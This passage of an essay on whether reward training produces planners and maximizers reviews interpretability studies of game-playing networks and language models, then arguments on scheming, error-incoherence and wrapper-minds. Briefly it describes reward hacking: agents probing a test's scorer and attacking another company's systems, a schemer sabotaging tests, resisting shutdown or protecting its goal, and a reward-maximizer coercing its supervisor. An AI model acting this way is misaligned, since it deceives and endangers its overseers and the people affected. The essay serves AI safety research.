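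But the value is crude, because the numbers in the path channels do not depend on a path's length, even though the reward includes a penalty for every step. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path connects the box to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Whether such a network "explicitly represents an objective", as the 2019 definition requires, depends on how strictly one reads that definition. The case for calling the network a planner is much stronger.

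### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. Its *policy network* takes in a position and assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass, without using the tree search. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues could only speculate about what such a network computes internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested Leela's policy network on about 22,500 chess puzzles in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They kept only puzzles that had a single winning first move and that Leela's policy network solved but a weaker network did not.

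The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues changed a small detail of the board, chosen to matter a lot to Leela but little to the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced the activations of one square at a time with those from the altered board. Besides the altered square and the square where the first move lands, one other square had a large effect, the one where the player's next move lands (the third move, counting both sides). Replacing its activations in one of the later layers reduced the probability of the correct first move from, for example, 50 percent to 13 percent.

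One of the network's attention heads, which move information between squares, often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting a single number in this head to zero substantially lowered the probability of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the third move with 92 percent accuracy. Together, these results show that the network uses information about a later move to choose the current one.

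Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they selected for positions where it would. In 83 percent of the puzzles, the opponent replied by moving to the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) confirmed that the type of position matters a great deal. The attention head from the earlier study was most important after a capture on the first landing square. If all three moves landed on different squares, changing any single head had little effect. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, though the probe's accuracy was low at that distance.

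Planning also requires considering alternatives, and the evidence that Leela's network does this is promising but incomplete. Cruz reports that the network considers more than one line of play, and that interfering with the squares of one line often leads it to choose the other. But when the opponent's reply landed on a separate square, interfering with that square had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle. A conventional chess program has to predict the opponent's replies. Probes suggest that Leela's network also represents them, but how it uses them is less clear than how it uses the player's own later moves.

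### When late layers override the winning move

Even a network that finds the right move by looking ahead may play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted a method for reading off the move that Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. They found many "forgotten puzzles", in which the move read from a middle layer was the winning one but the final output was a different move.

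Using nearly the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten positions and 23,601 that the network solved. Almost half of the forgotten positions led to checkmate. Forgetting is common in difficult tactical puzzles, but both sets contain only such puzzles, so these numbers don't mean that the network forgets a quarter of all winning moves.

The middle layers do not seem to have simply guessed the right move in the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on these puzzles, they got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could still predict the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. Leela also has a second output, which predicts the result of the game. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move above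 the position after the move the network preferred.

In 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move began a line that included a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced that move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that late layers favour safe play. To test this, they calculated a change in the activations that would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and applied it shortly before the final layer. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

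This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the problem. The figure probably overstates how well the change reverses the forgetting, though, because a push towards aggressive moves helps with any puzzle whose solution is a sacrifice. In a broader collection of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also solved 34.4 percent of those no layer had solved before. It produced 519 new successes and 129 new failures in that collection. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the network implements its preference for safe play.

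The late layers also greatly improve play in ordinary games. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network had a rating of 2268 and the version without the last layer had 1670. Avoiding risky sacrifices usually works well in ordinary games because most of them fail, but it goes wrong in puzzles, which people select because an unusual move wins.

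Leela also provides limited evidence about training for reward, because its policy network learns to imitate a planner's output and does not learn directly from winning or losing. The engine plays games against itself, using a tree search to choose its moves, and the policy network then learns to match how often the search visited each move. The network may have acquired look-ahead because that is a good way to predict which moves the search will visit most.

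However, the search used in Leela's training doesn't explain the forgetting. Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the forgotten puzzles, and its most visited move was correct in 99.4 percent of them. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned to play the winning move. Training gave the network a preference for safety that works in most games, and the network applied it even where its own look-ahead indicated a different move.

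### Many local rules in an Othello network

In Othello, players take turns placing pieces on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. The trapped pieces then change colour. Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights, trained on sequences of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. Its input doesn't include the board, but earlier experiments had found that it represents the board internally and that editing this representation changes its predictions to match.

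In 2024, researchers investigated how a game-playing network works out the state of the board and the legal moves. The network seemed to rely on many independent rules for small parts of the board, whereas a programmer would write a short procedure that updates the board after each move and then checks every line. One rule applies when someone plays on square A4 and the two squares to its right, B4 and C4, are occupied. It makes the network more confident that three squares in that row belong to the opponent. The rule is often right, but it can be wrong if B4 or C4 already belongs to the player, and later layers then have to correct the result.

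The group found similarly specialized neurons for predicting legal moves. Single neurons in three of the eight layers almost perfectly detected about three quarters of the 1,036 patterns of pieces that can make a move legal. Other neurons responded to how far the game had progressed, which helps because the corners, for instance, are never available in the first few moves. Disabling the pattern neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the relevant move by only 1.5 percentage points on average, so no single neuron seems to matter much.

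The researchers called this an interim result. Their best guess was that the network is only a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm. They also worried that the network was much too large for its task, which may have let it memorize rules that a smaller network would not have had room for.

Later critics questioned whether the network could implement a short procedure. A game can last 60 moves, and updating the board one move at a time would then take 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also cannot feed a finished board from a late layer back into an early one. Many approximate rules working in parallel may therefore be close to the best that a network with this architecture can do.

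The contrast between heuristics and algorithms is also open to doubt. An electronic circuit that adds two long numbers in parallel consists of many simple logical operations, none of which looks like addition, yet a short recipe generates the whole circuit. The network's rules could also have a short description if they are copies of a few general rules, with one copy for each part of the board. A later student project described rules of this kind, each specifying a direction, a number of pieces to flip and the square where the line ends. But the network still has to store each copy separately, and the earlier argument that planners save space depends on how much a network must store.

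The Othello result is therefore relevant to the compression argument, but much less relevant to whether difficult tasks favour planning. The network was trained on random games and was not rewarded for winning. Looking ahead would not help it predict legal moves, because a move's legality doesn't depend on what happens afterwards.

### What the three games have in common

| | Sokoban network | Leela's policy network | Othello-GPT |
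|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Solve a puzzle | Choose a good chess move | Predict legal moves |
| Training signal | Reward for solving levels | Move counts from a tree search | Next moves in random games |
| Architecture | Memory in the shape of the board, three layers run three times per move | 15 layers, one pass per position | 8 layers, one pass per move |
| Main finding | Plans that grow from both ends | Look-ahead in some positions, sometimes overridden | Many local rules |

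The three networks differ in task, training and architecture, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. But the task alone makes it unsurprising that Othello-GPT showed no sign of planning while the other two did, because those two had to choose moves whose value depended on later moves.

Only the Sokoban network learned its planning directly from reward, so it is the best evidence here for step 3 of the claim, that small improvements in reward can lead from random weights to a planner. Its training conditions were favourable, because even a partial plan can bring a box or two to a target and earn some reward. The rules of the game were also the same in all 900,000 training levels, so kernels that predict the effect of a push were useful in every level.

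The architecture probably helped as well. The network applies the kernels at every square, so they can extend a path across the whole board, and its repeating layers let it apply them many times. However, neither repetition nor memory seems to be essential, since Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a conventional network that was trained on Sokoban and had no memory. They regard it as an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

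The planning ability these networks learned is far from general. The Sokoban network can handle larger boards and more boxes, but its kernels represent only how boxes and the player move on a grid. In 2019, Guez and colleagues described its planning as tailored to the domain. Leela's look-ahead similarly relies on attention heads that follow the moves of particular chess pieces, and it works differently in different types of positions.

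Heuristics also remained important in both networks that look ahead. The Sokoban network tends to choose straight paths and the first path to connect, and it often walks in circles, which gives it time to plan. In Leela, a bias toward safe moves can override a winning line the network has already found. Researchers who find a planning mechanism therefore still have to show how much it controls the network's behaviour.

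Every aim that researchers found in these networks ends with the game. The Sokoban network's aim is capped, because nothing is left to pursue once all four boxes are on their targets. If the network has made a level unsolvable, it walks in circles until time runs out. But its training never offered reward beyond the current level, so a planner that sought more would have gained nothing by it. The result shows that reward can produce a planner without an open-ended aim, but it doesn't show what happens when more reward is always available.

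## What language models show so far

A language model can plan by working out something about later words within the single pass that produces the next token, or by writing a plan down and reading it back. Planning within a pass leaves no trace in the text, so researchers have to look for it in the model's activations, as they did with networks that play Sokoban and chess.

### Sums without a procedure

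Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that four language models did arithmetic using a large collection of small rules rather than one procedure for every pair of numbers. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =" and took the next token as the answer, so the models could not write out any working. They then replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem to see which components changed the answer.

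In Llama3-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the later layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 percent, are enough to get the arithmetic right. One of these neurons is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more likely. Several overlapping rules like this one can together pick out a single answer, such as 158. If a second rule favoured results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would fit both, and a third rule favouring results from 140 to 160 would leave only 158.

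Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to a recognizable pattern of this kind. The rules already explained most of the models' answers early in training, so there is no sign that the models used a neat procedure first.

This result counts against the compression argument, since column subtraction has a far shorter description than thousands of overlapping rules. It is weaker evidence about planning, because subtraction needs no look-ahead, the models had learned by predicting text, and a single pass leaves little room for a method that carries digits one at a time. A model that writes out its working can do column subtraction in the text, whatever its neurons do within each pass.

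### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Some words do depend on later ones. A model must already have selected "accountant" to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on sentences like this.

They define *latent planning* by two conditions on an internal representation of a later word or idea. The representation must cause the model to produce that word further on (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that prepares for it (backward planning). Predicting the later word with a probe isn't enough to show planning, because a probe could also predict the output of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and such counting takes no planning. A model that represents "Austin" while completing "The capital of Texas is" doesn't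 meet the backward condition, because it would have written "is" anyway.

All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but only the largest was also reliable with "an". The two smallest wrote "a" every time. An inability to predict the following word doesn't explain such errors. In a similar task about dogs, the smaller models could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

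The researchers used *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's computation as many features, each ideally standing for one concept. In the largest model, features for "accountant" activate others that promote "an". Switching off the planning features made the models worse at producing "an". Making them five times as strong corrected many failures, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither change had much effect on "a", so the features seem to matter mainly when the model has to depart from its usual choice.

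The "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" mostly through intermediate steps. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features before changing these ones, the effects became much weaker. This counts against the simpler explanation that the "accountant" features raise the probability directly, by an accident of how the network stores words.

The model chooses its current word to suit a later one, which would be hard to do for many different nouns with a fixed rule about the preceding text. This is still less than planning in the sense of comparing courses of action. The experiment doesn't show the model considering "a bookkeeper" and rejecting it.

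### How seldom the models plan further ahead

Most of this planning disappears over the length of a line of verse. Given the first line of a couplet, the largest Qwen-3 model in the study produced a full rhyme about 60 percent of the time, but it began the second line with little preparation for its ending. Features that detect the approaching line break caused the model to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line only near the end of the second.

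At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen then strengthened the features for a different rhyme. The larger models often switched to the new rhyme and changed the words leading up to it. But the changed words did not help the models reach the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word and kept strengthening the same features, the models produced the new rhyme about as often after the original wording as after the altered wording. In a small minority of couplets, the researchers found features that set up a short phrase, such as "in the night", and larger models responded to these more often.

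They conclude that planning develops piecemeal, with separate mechanisms for articles and for verse. They think a model learns to plan where planning most reduces its training errors, and only after it has exhausted simpler ways to reduce them. This differs from the view that a general search routine appears once and then serves every task.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested fourteen models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights, to find where in the text a planned rhyme is represented. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the second line had begun. When the researchers replaced those activations, at every layer, with ones from a poem that rhymed differently, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in 67 percent of its completions. No other model did so in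 more than 7 percent. In those models, the rhyme was readable at the line break but not used there, and they relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

Size alone can't explain why Gemma-3-27B is the exception, since the largest Llama has more than twice as many weights. In Gemma, five attention heads carry most of the information from the rhyming word to the line break. The result is based on only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui show that the stored rhyme determines the last word (forward planning), but not that Gemma builds the line to lead up to it.

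Pretraining may discourage planning. When a model wrongly predicts "a", the training text supplies the correct "an" before the next prediction, which makes "accountant" easy to predict. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained on their own output may therefore face more pressure to plan. Such pressure would support the claim about reward, but they did not test for it, and neither study compares a model before and after such training.

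### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Training on checkable answers raises a model's scores, either because the model has learned new ways of reasoning or because it uses its old ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart with a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* in a single attempt,

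pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

Suppose that training makes a model much better at problem A and makes it abandon the one approach that occasionally solved problem B:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is more likely to give a good answer on a single attempt, but the untrained model can solve more of the problems if it gets enough attempts.

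Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them when *k* was in the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percent ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' results. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems where it had reached the right answer, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

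They also found that the base model could already produce the kind of reasoning the trained models used. They concluded that the trained models' abilities came from the base model and were limited by it, whereas learning from a stronger model's answers could add new ones. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning tends towards solutions close to the original model. If their conclusion held in general, training for reward could strengthen planning that a model had learned from text but could not create it from scratch.

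In June 2026, Chen, Zheng and colleagues replied in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. During training, a model typically makes about eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated *p* is 1/8, and pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of approaches the model tries and so reduce its chance of solving other problems. Pass@256 would then fall even if the model had gained some abilities.

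They slightly overstate the argument. A problem with a true *p* of 1 percent will produce at least one success in eight attempts about 8 percent of the time, and its pass@256 is 92 percent, so it can still improve a little. But their experiments support the main point. They trained a mathematics model with 7 billion weights for twenty passes through a set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. When they restricted training to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above that of the base model on difficult benchmarks. Because every attempt at such a problem has failed, training can only make those attempts less likely, which makes others more likely.

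Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Solving such previously failed problems is better evidence of new ability than a higher average score, but it isn't proof. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 77 percent of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems on rare occasions.

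If a model never produces a solution, standard training has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that this happens on the problems that most require new patterns of reasoning. The usual remedy is a curriculum, in which easier problems prepare the model for harder ones.

For long tasks, it also becomes harder to distinguish new abilities from more reliable old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the chance of success shrinks exponentially as a chain of reasoning gets longer, so making each step more reliable can let a model reach solutions it couldn't reach before. This is the same arithmetic Byrnes applies to the twenty-step problem, but the paper uses it to explain how new abilities emerge. It would apply to planning too, since a plan works only if the model gets several operations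 right in a row.

Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features associated with reasoning that were close to zero early in reinforcement learning and clearly positive by its end. It also reports a stable core of features that the base model already had and training only amplified. The paper describes the 13 as reasoning that training built from scratch, but the result does not link them to planning.

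The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute "fundamental and unresolved". *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pretraining, but says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. Combining existing skills may be enough to produce a planner, because pretrained models can already propose actions, predict the results and judge those results. The evidence that reinforcement learning does not create new abilities comes mostly from fairly small models that answer self-contained questions. Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might go further with longer training and repeated interaction with an environment.

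### Planning only when it helps

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri et al., 2025) reports that planning more often is not always an advantage. Language-model agents that planned before every action used more computation and did worse on long tasks, although agents that never planned were limited too. A plausible reason is that agents that keep replanning abandon plans they should have finished.

They then trained agents to decide when to write a new plan. The agents learned first from examples and then by reinforcement learning in Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials and makes tools. These agents learned faster and reached more complex goals.

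This supports a qualified version of step 2. Reward favoured planning at some moments and acting on an existing plan, or on habit, at others. The trained agent resembles the Sokoban network that learned to walk in circles while its plan improved, since both learned a habit of planning when it is worth the effort. The agents had also seen examples of such planning before any training with reward, so the experiment doesn't show that reward alone would have produced it.

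### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Another way to look for maximizers is to study how models fail. A planner that steadily pursues the wrong outcome should keep arriving at that outcome. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, consider the alternative that capable models mostly fail in a different way each time. They ran the same model on the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

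Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how widely the separate attempts scatter around that average. The *error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ Variance / Σ Error

where both sums run over all the questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its average is right and only the scatter is wrong.

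For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured both parts as Kullback-Leibler divergences. The bias term compares the correct answer with the model's averaged prediction, and the variance term compares the averaged prediction with each separate one. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed. If a test passes in a share *q* of the runs, then

(1 − *q*) = (1 − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

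with the error on the left, followed by the squared bias and the variance. Dividing the variance by the error gives *q*. The error-incoherence on a single test is therefore the same number as its pass rate, which matters for what the measure can show.

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and safety questions, such as whether they would accept being switched off. Some also repaired software in SWE-bench. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. The research was done in the summer of 2025, and much stronger models had replaced these by late 2026.

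Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions, in every task and model. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate. Telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, as expected statistically.

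Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In the paper's small survey, one group of people ranked animals, organisations, AI models and famous humans by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent.

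### Training a network to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also built a controlled case in which a network learns to act as an optimizer. They started with a bowl-shaped function,

*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*)

whose lowest point is *b*. Here *x* has four coordinates, and *A* makes the bowl fifty times as curved in one direction as in another, which makes the descent awkward. A conventional program walked down this bowl in small steps of fixed length from 20,000 starting points. Transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million weights then learned to predict each step from the current position. Finally, each transformer had to walk on its own for 2,048 steps.

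The transformers' error-incoherence rose during the walk. As the networks got larger, they ended closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

That is a reasonable description, but "variance" means something different here. The networks always wrote their most likely next token, so two walks from the same starting point were identical. The variance is therefore the scatter of end points from different starting points. If a network always stops slightly short of the target, and its starting points surround the target, its end points will too. Their average will be right, so the formula will count this consistent fault as variance. The networks learned by imitation, so the experiment can't show how training for reward would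 change them.

### What the critics and the authors agree on

The longest criticism, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects mainly to using error-incoherence to infer how dangerous misaligned systems would be. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have very high error-incoherence but would hardly ever fail, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would be perfectly coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that he would still much prefer the model with the tiny bias, because when it did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, it would probably not pursue the same one in every copy and at every moment.

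Another objection in the critique is that a consistent error can come from a lack of ability rather than an aim. Small networks that can't follow the optimizer's path have a large bias, but they aren't aiming at something else. This objection seems right, and it also applies to the examination questions, where a model that gives the same wrong answer about chemistry thirty times probably has a misconception.

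Sohl-Dickstein argues that the measure would detect a deceptive schemer, because a schemer consistently brings about an outcome that its developers don't want. This is true only if the schemer does so in most attempts. An agent might write sound code in nine runs out of ten and deliberately break the same test in the tenth. Its error-incoherence on that test would be 90 percent, even though every failure serves the same purpose. A commenter added that good play in some games requires randomness. A poker player who always bluffed with the same hands would soon lose, so the best strategy looks inconsistent from one game to the next.

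One defender of the paper gave a better reason to care about the results. On a common view of misalignment, a system's general competence carries over to new situations better than its intended aim does. Such a system would competently pursue the wrong aim, so its failures should be consistent. Frequent inconsistent failures would count against this view. The inference is sound, but it requires tasks that would reveal a different aim. Science questions and software tests mostly reveal a lack of knowledge or care.

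Another critic questioned the comparison of long and short attempts at the same question, arguing that for many questions a short argument can make only one or two answers plausible, while a long one can support several. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. The correlation between length and variation would still hold, and it may be enough for predicting how a model will fail on long tasks. But the objection weakens the idea that long reasoning causes a model to lose track of its aim.

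Hägele and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state leads to the next by fixed rules, with some randomness. Among such systems, those that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero", so a system picked at random would practically never be one. The critique's objection is that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet language models write it very well because training doesn't pick systems at random. Counting arguments about goals fail for the same reason. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison and said it was his point, since nearly every useful property takes hard work to train. He added that developers do work hard to reduce errors, but not to change how the remaining errors divide between bias and variance. This reply is fair, but it reduces the argument to the claim that optimizers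 won't appear without effort, and the dispute is about systems that developers put a great deal of effort into.

Hägele and colleagues conceded some points. One of them agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that the measure concerns whether errors agree across separate attempts. In their revised blog post, they describe the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the rise in error-incoherence on long tasks their most robust finding. They keep an exception, that a model may coherently pursue the wrong thing if developers reward it, and they recommend more research on that danger.

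### Inconsistent failures from capable planners

A system can plan well and still fail inconsistently. Suppose an agent makes a good 50-step plan and carries out each step correctly 99 percent of the time. It will complete about 60 percent of its attempts. The rest will fail at different steps and look unrelated, even though the agent had the same aim each time. With 200 steps, it would complete only about 13 percent, with the same aim and planning ability. Such slips may explain part of the rise in error-incoherence with length.

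The agent's successes would reveal more about its aim than its failures do, especially if it still succeeded after someone blocked its usual route. No measure of how its errors vary would show whether it could do this. Such evidence would have to come from agents that work for a long time in surroundings they can change.

o3's increasing reasoning about graders was an early hint that such agents might aim for a high score. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test attacked another company's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. If METR is right, their planning was directed at a score, but one case can't show how much of this came from training for reward and how much from what the models had already learned from text.

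## Whether a planner must also be a maximizer

An agent that plans for a high score may still stop once it has one. Step 4 of the claim is that the planners training produces do not stop. The simplest argument for this step is that developers keep making training tasks harder, so the number of points needed for a reward might rise from 70 to 90 during a training run. A policy that always stops at 80 points would do well at first and then fail every task, while one that always collects as many points as it can would avoid this failure. The second policy would therefore earn more reward in the long run, and training would favour it.

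This is a good argument against planners with a fixed cap. But a planner might also find out the passing threshold and stop there, and it would pass just as often as the maximizer. Defenders of step 4 have to explain why training would favour a maximizer over that planner too. Ruthenis and Byrnes both have arguments that might explain this.

### Ruthenis's case for a single aim

A *wrapper-mind* is a system whose general problem-solving abilities all serve one fixed goal. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), nostalgebraist criticized the idea that advanced AI would have this structure. Ruthenis answered such criticism in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*. His argument, including a refinement he made in the comments, has four premises.

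1. Training keeps correcting a policy in the direction of higher reward, so it tends to end at policies that need little correction.
2. If the environments are varied enough, the heuristics for all of them will not fit in the policy's memory. The policy has to produce new heuristics in new situations, so training builds a generator of heuristics.
3. The generator needs something to aim at. Any stand-in for reward will come apart from reward in at least one environment, and training corrects the policy there. With enough variety, only an aim at reward itself, or at something very close to it, escapes correction.
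4. In some environments, resources are scarce or success is unlikely, and the policy can't know in advance when this will happen. Sooner or later, spending on another goal or missing a chance to gain resources will lose it the reward. Training therefore removes other goals and instils a drive to take every such chance.

Ruthenis concludes that training pushes towards a system that pursues only reward, as strongly as it can. He doesn't expect real training to get all the way there, because it is imperfect, and he suggests that humans got about halfway.

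Critics mainly attacked the third premise. One asked in the discussion why the network couldn't just generate the aim "win this game of Go" from the situation in front of it, since that would take up less space than representing reward and then working out what reward requires here. Another quoted nostalgebraist's view that human abilities are general tools, which people can use for many different goals without a fixed goal directing them.

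Ruthenis replied that training improves the generator only when the policy uses it for something that earns reward. Suppose a boat-racing agent sometimes uses its generator to find ways to win and sometimes to find ways to draw pretty circles on the water. Reward strengthens the habit of looking for ways to win, and the agent never gets better at drawing circles. His critics thought that practice at almost any goal in a complex environment would improve a general tool like the generator, whatever the training program rewards.

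Ruthenis seems right that something has to direct the generator, and that it has to work in every environment. But "find out what the current task requires, and do that" is a stable aim that also works in every environment, and it is met as soon as the task is done. The third premise therefore supports a planner with a constant way of choosing its targets, and only the fourth supports one that always seeks more.

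The fourth premise depends heavily on the policy lacking information about its task. Suppose that one task in twenty is so tight that a policy passes only if it first collects extra supplies, which takes 50 steps at a penalty of 0.001 per step. If the reward for passing is 1, a policy that always collects the supplies gains an average of 0.05 per task but loses 0.05 to the penalty, so its net gain is zero. A policy that collects them only on tight tasks gains the same 0.05 and loses an average of only 0.0025. Always collecting supplies is better only if the policy can't identify the tight tasks in time, and if either tight tasks are common or the penalty for collecting supplies is small.

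Scarcity penalizes a policy for using resources on other things before the task is done, but it gives the policy no reason to continue afterwards.

The critics also raised more general objections. A policy can avoid correction without pursuing reward, for instance by no longer trying anything new. Removing every stand-in for reward might take a trillion episodes, and a capable system might have settled on one after the first million and found a way to protect it. Constant changes of environment could also prevent any stable motive from forming. Most of these objections concern what the system would aim at. They do little to support the case for capped aims, because a system with the wrong aim could still pursue it without limit.

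### Byrnes on planning toward a reward function

Byrnes's argument for maximization is shorter because he mostly discusses systems in which programmers build the planner themselves. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes the usual parts of such a system, including a model of the world, a value function that estimates how good a situation is, and a rule for taking the actions that the model and value function predict will lead to high future reward. Each of these is a separate piece of source code. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026), his fullest recent statement, Byrnes argues that such algorithms "ruthlessly maximize a thing" because their designers built them to do so.

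They maximize a function in computer code, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write one about the real world whose maximum would be good for people. He suggests putting the words "ruthlessly maximize" in front of any proposed reward. For example, it is easy to imagine that a system rewarded whenever its supervisor presses an "approve" button would be helpful. The added words make it easier to see that the system might also kidnap the supervisor's children to get more presses.

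One of his examples is a program that a graduate student evolved to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. It learned to request moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed, so it won by default. The game offered it nothing beyond a single win, and an evolved program need not have planned anything. The example is therefore evidence that optimization finds loopholes, but not that it always produces maximizers.

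The same goes for the reward function of a planner that programmers have built. The total reward the planner can get is limited if the function gives 1 for an approved task and nothing afterwards, but unlimited if it rewards every press of the button.

Byrnes answers the objection that real systems optimize imperfectly. If a system wants nothing, he expects developers to keep researching until they build one with long-term goals, because difficult projects such as the moon landing need someone who explicitly wants the result. A system that wants a mixture of things is safer only if the mixture includes real concern for people. One that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be just as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips.

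This makes his conclusion largely independent of step 4. He defines a "ruthless sociopath" as lacking intrinsic concern for whether people live or die, and a planner with a capped aim could lack that too. Someone can therefore doubt that training produces maximizers and still accept most of his warning.

His argument also gives limited support to step 4, which is about planners that training finds. In *model-free* reinforcement learning, where programmers don't build in a planner, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* grants that planning may or may not arise, and that its goal may or may not match the reward. Byrnes thinks he and his opponents often talk past each other because they have model-free methods in mind and he doesn't.

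Developers could restrain a planner by penalizing plans unlike any it has seen before. Byrnes expects them to weaken this penalty sooner or later, because the reason to build such a planner is to get new ideas. Commercial pressure of this kind could remove a limit even if training for reward left it in place.

### A planner that finishes the task and stops

The strongest alternative to a maximizer is a planner that does what the current task requires and then stops. Suppose a policy needs ten steps to orient itself in a task, then collects one point per step until it stops or reaches step 300. The task states a target score, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. If extra steps carry no penalty, a policy that always stops at 80 points earns the reward when the target is 70 but not when it is 90. A policy that reads the target and stops there earns the reward in both cases, and so does one that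 always continues to step 300.

With a cost of 0.001 per step, the last two no longer tie:

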